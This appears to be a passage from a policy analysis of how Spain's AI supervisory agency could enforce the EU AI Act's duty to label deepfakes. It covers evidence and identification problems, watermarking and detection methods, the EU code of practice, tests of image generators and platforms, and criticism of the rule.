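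AESIA must then prove that AI made or altered the clip, because the accused is presumed innocent. The party leader's denial suggests that the clip is false, but an impersonator or ordinary editing could also have produced it. Neither of those would make it a deepfake under the AI Act. Better evidence would be a machine-readable mark, records from the provider of the AI generator, or the project files of whoever made the clip.

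Cases against anonymous accounts will probably fail most often at the next step, finding the person responsible. Article 36 lets AESIA question possible offenders. If it cannot identify them by other means, it can request essential data from public bodies, including the tax and social security authorities. Such records can reveal the company behind a trade name, but not the owner of an anonymous account. The social network may have more information. Article 36 does not mention social networks, but AESIA might be able to use its general powers under EU market surveillance law instead. Connection records are harder to get. A Spanish law of 2007 requires telecoms companies to retain them but allows disclosure only for serious crimes and with a judge's authorisation, and failing to label a video is not a crime.

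The account might instead belong to a company abroad. AESIA could fine the company, but would struggle to collect the money if it had no assets in the EU.

Even if AESIA finds the account's owner in Spain, it must show that the labelling duty covers them. The duty does not cover private individuals who make clips for fun or people who only repost someone else's, so AESIA could spend months tracing an account whose owner is exempt. To prove professional use, it would need evidence such as advertising income, invoices or a contract with a political party.

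Once AESIA opens proceedings for a serious offence, Article 35 gives it 18 months to decide and notify the accused. Preliminary enquiries do not count towards the 18 months. If AESIA misses the deadline, the case lapses, and AESIA can start again only if the three-year limit for serious offences has not passed. Under Spain's general law on administrative procedure, the time spent on a lapsed case still counts towards that limit. So if AESIA opened a case six months after a one-off broadcast and ran out of time, it would have a year left to open another.

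Eighteen months is too long when a vote is a week away. AESIA can act fastest by requiring a correction as soon as it receives the complaint. In urgent cases, Article 37 also allows provisional measures before proceedings begin. Its examples, such as disabling a generator or warning its users, concern AI systems rather than individual videos, but the list is not exhaustive, so AESIA could perhaps order a label. Ordering a video's removal would be riskier, because Article 20 of the constitution allows only judges to order the seizure of publications. For either order, AESIA would need to identify a recipient.

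### How marking helps to prove that AI made a clip

AESIA could enforce the duty more easily if every generator marked its output. Providers can attach signed metadata, a record of the file's origin with a cryptographic signature that exposes later changes but cannot restore the record if it is removed. The best-known standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that developed it. However, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) points out that metadata is easy to remove and that social networks often strip it automatically when people upload a file.

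An invisible watermark is a pattern in the image or sound, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. Providers can add it to finished content or build it in during generation. The second method is more resilient, according to the survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025). Editing can still damage a watermark, a detector normally recognises only the kinds it was built for, and some models add no watermark.

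A provider could also log a fingerprint (a short code computed from the content) of everything its system generates, and compare suspicious clips with the stored codes. This can work after the metadata is gone, and the provider's account records might lead AESIA to the customer. However, a provider can only recognise its own output, and a permanent record of what people generate reduces their privacy.

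After-the-fact detectors work without the provider's help. They use statistical traces of AI generation to estimate how likely it is that a clip is artificial. False positives are a serious problem when most of the material is genuine. If AESIA scanned 10,000 campaign videos, 100 of them deepfakes, with a detector that catches 90% of deepfakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos, the detector would flag 90 deepfakes and 495 genuine videos. About 85% of the flagged videos would be genuine. Such a detector could help AESIA decide what to examine, but its results could hardly justify a fine.

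A recognised watermark is much stronger evidence, but the absence of one proves very little. Even a perfect watermark would not show who published the clip or whether they did so professionally.

### The EU code of practice

No single technique is good enough, so the EU's code of practice on marking and labelling combines several. The final version dates from 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026).

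Providers that sign must put an imperceptible watermark in their output and, where the file format supports metadata, add a signed and time-stamped record as a second layer. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that the watermark requirements are less strict for texts of under 200 tokens, or very roughly 150 words. Logging and fingerprinting are optional. IPTC (2026), the technical standards body for the news media, lists further commitments:

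- Providers leave existing metadata marks in place when users feed marked material into their systems, as far as this is technically feasible.
- Their terms of use forbid customers to strip metadata deliberately.
- They give the public a free way to check whether their system made something.
- By 2 February 2027 they make these checks interoperable.

The last commitment would greatly help AESIA. Fact-checkers now have to try each company's detector in turn, which is slow and makes it easy to miss the right one. Deployers who sign the code agree to label content with a standard set of EU icons.

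The code is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that do not sign must show that their own measures are adequate, and national authorities will assess them individually. The Commission says enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. This should save AESIA work, because checking whether an advertising agency used the right icon is easier than arguing about what "clear and distinguishable" means.

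By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The European Commission's list did not include xAI, which makes Grok, or the image-generator companies Midjourney and Stability AI. The energy company Iberdrola had signed the section for deployers, but no Spanish political party had. Parties are not legally required to sign, but one that did would have told voters in advance how it would label its videos.

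WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, wanted the second draft to be stronger on privacy, on keeping the record of a file's origin intact, on open-weight models and on public reporting. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are probably the hardest of these problems for AESIA, because the developer has no log of what people make when they run a model on their own computers.

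### What tests of generators and platforms found

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators before the marking duty applied. They asked each for a picture of a PhD student and a deepfake of Donald Trump at McDonald's, or of a flood in Maastricht if it refused to depict Trump. They then searched the images for metadata, known watermarks and fingerprints, and checked the providers' documentation.

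| Type of system | Tested | Machine-readable mark | Automatic visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Another developer's model, used through an online connection | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| Model on the hosting site Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Others' models under the company's own brand | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 19 (38%) | 4 (8%) |

Of the 19 systems with a mark, five marked only some of their images and six relied on ordinary metadata alone. Five further systems added visible labels that users could switch off or pay to remove.

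These figures are a baseline, not a compliance rate, and they may be too low because the researchers could have missed undisclosed watermarks. The last column counts generators that stamp a label on every image, but the AI Act makes the deployer responsible for the label, and a deployer can add one later. The 8% is therefore weak evidence of how often advertisers or parties label their deepfakes.

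The gap between large and small companies is more informative. Many small companies used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, whose own products or code included watermarks, but the small companies' images often lacked them. The providers' location is another difficulty for AESIA. Outside Hugging Face, only three of the 40 systems had a provider in the EU, by the authors' count. One was the Spanish company Freepik, whose images had neither a mark nor a label.

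Marks also have to survive publication. Meta says it has worked on identifying and labelling AI content on its platforms since February 2024 (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). But in October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with signed metadata to eight social platforms, and only YouTube disclosed that it was artificial. The same year Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, made 516 test posts of AI content on several platforms, and only about 30% were correctly labelled. Both tests predate the labelling duty, which does not require social networks to label other people's posts.

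### AESIA's powers and resources

AESIA has had a statute since August 2023, so it can already advise companies and study what they publish, but it cannot fine them under Article 50. A later act would only partly solve this, because Spain's constitution forbids retroactive penalties. If a company published an unlabelled deepfake in October 2026 and deleted it in November, Spain can never fine it for the missing label. If the deepfake were still online when a new act took effect, AESIA could argue that the breach was continuing.

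Some of the most important marking cases may never reach AESIA. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which would seem to include ChatGPT and Gemini. The Spanish bill left out offences that EU law reserves for the Commission. AESIA would still oversee the smaller generators, and the advertisers, media companies and parties that publish deepfakes.

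Enforcing the labelling duty would have been a lot of work for AESIA, which had many other duties under the bill. It was also made responsible for high-risk AI in areas such as schools, employment and critical infrastructure, and for several prohibited practices. It would have run the complaints desk for every AI authority in Spain and set up the national test environment for new systems. If certain sectoral authorities reported that they lacked the means to supervise AI, AESIA would have had to take over from them. The bill gave no staff numbers or budget for any of this work.

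The promised reform of AESIA would have covered its resources as well as its independence, with freedom from instructions, fixed terms for its directors and a closed list of grounds for dismissing them. But the timetable was weak, because the provision only requires the government to start the legislative process within six months, while the preamble gives six months as the deadline for adapting the agency. A new bill should set a date for finishing the reform and specify how many inspectors AESIA will have.

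Spanish authorities have already used existing law to punish people for some AI images. In 2024 a juvenile court in Badajoz put 15 schoolchildren on probation for a year for creating and sharing fake AI nudes of girls in the town of Almendralejo. In 2025 the Spanish Data Protection Agency fined a person €2,000, reduced to €1,200 after discounts, for spreading AI-generated nude images of a minor. In both cases the authorities could identify the people responsible and the victims. The labelling offence would probably not have applied to any of the offenders, because they were private individuals.

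This supports a warning from Anabel Arias of the consumer federation CECU, interviewed in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* (de la Serna, 2026). She thinks people should lower their expectations of the AI Act because, unlike EU data protection law, it regulates a technology and is not a framework for protecting rights.

### Is the rule unworkable?

Enrique Dans, a professor of innovation at IE University, thinks fines are the wrong tool. In his El Español column *Multas millonarias por deepfakes* (2025), he argued that a Spanish fine would hardly affect an election deepfake published from a server abroad. He also doubted that anyone could design an indelible mark. He wrote that large platforms would cope with the rule, but start-ups would have to pay for labelling technology while unsure what counted as AI-generated content. He found it contradictory for the government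 to offer companies about €150 million in AI subsidies and then threaten them with huge fines. He preferred digital education, transparency from platforms and international cooperation.

Dans is right that the duty is hard to enforce against foreign servers, and anonymous domestic accounts are nearly as difficult. His argument about costs is less convincing, because he used the mistaken figure of €35 million and treated labelling as a Spanish addition to EU rules, when the duty comes from EU law. Labelling is also usually quick for a deployer, who can put an icon on a video in minutes. Deciding whether the video needs one can take longer, although the Commission's guidelines have settled some of the doubts Dans had in 2025.

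The burden on small *providers* is more serious. A start-up that builds an app on somebody else's model must ensure that the output is marked, even if the model's developer did not supply a mark. López replied in general terms in September 2026 that Spain should control the risks of AI without giving up its potential, El Plural reported. That aim is sensible but does not reduce the burden on start-ups.

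Marking AI-generated content at the source might make the labelling duty easier to enforce. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that a few developers supply the models behind a large number of apps. If those developers built in marks that survived in their customers' products, start-ups would have little to add, and people who wanted unmarked images would have to remove the marks. The 2025 results show that this does not happen automatically, but the code of practice allows model developers to sign the providers' section, and Black Forest Labs has done so. Google says it is also working with other companies, including OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA, to promote trust across platforms (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*).

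If marking were widespread, AESIA would have to argue much less over whether a clip is artificial. It would still have to decide whether the clip could mislead people and whether a deployer was responsible for it. These questions are easiest when an advertiser or political party has published the clip under its own name. Such organisations also have the most to lose from a fine and a published decision, so AESIA would need to catch only a few to change how the rest behave.
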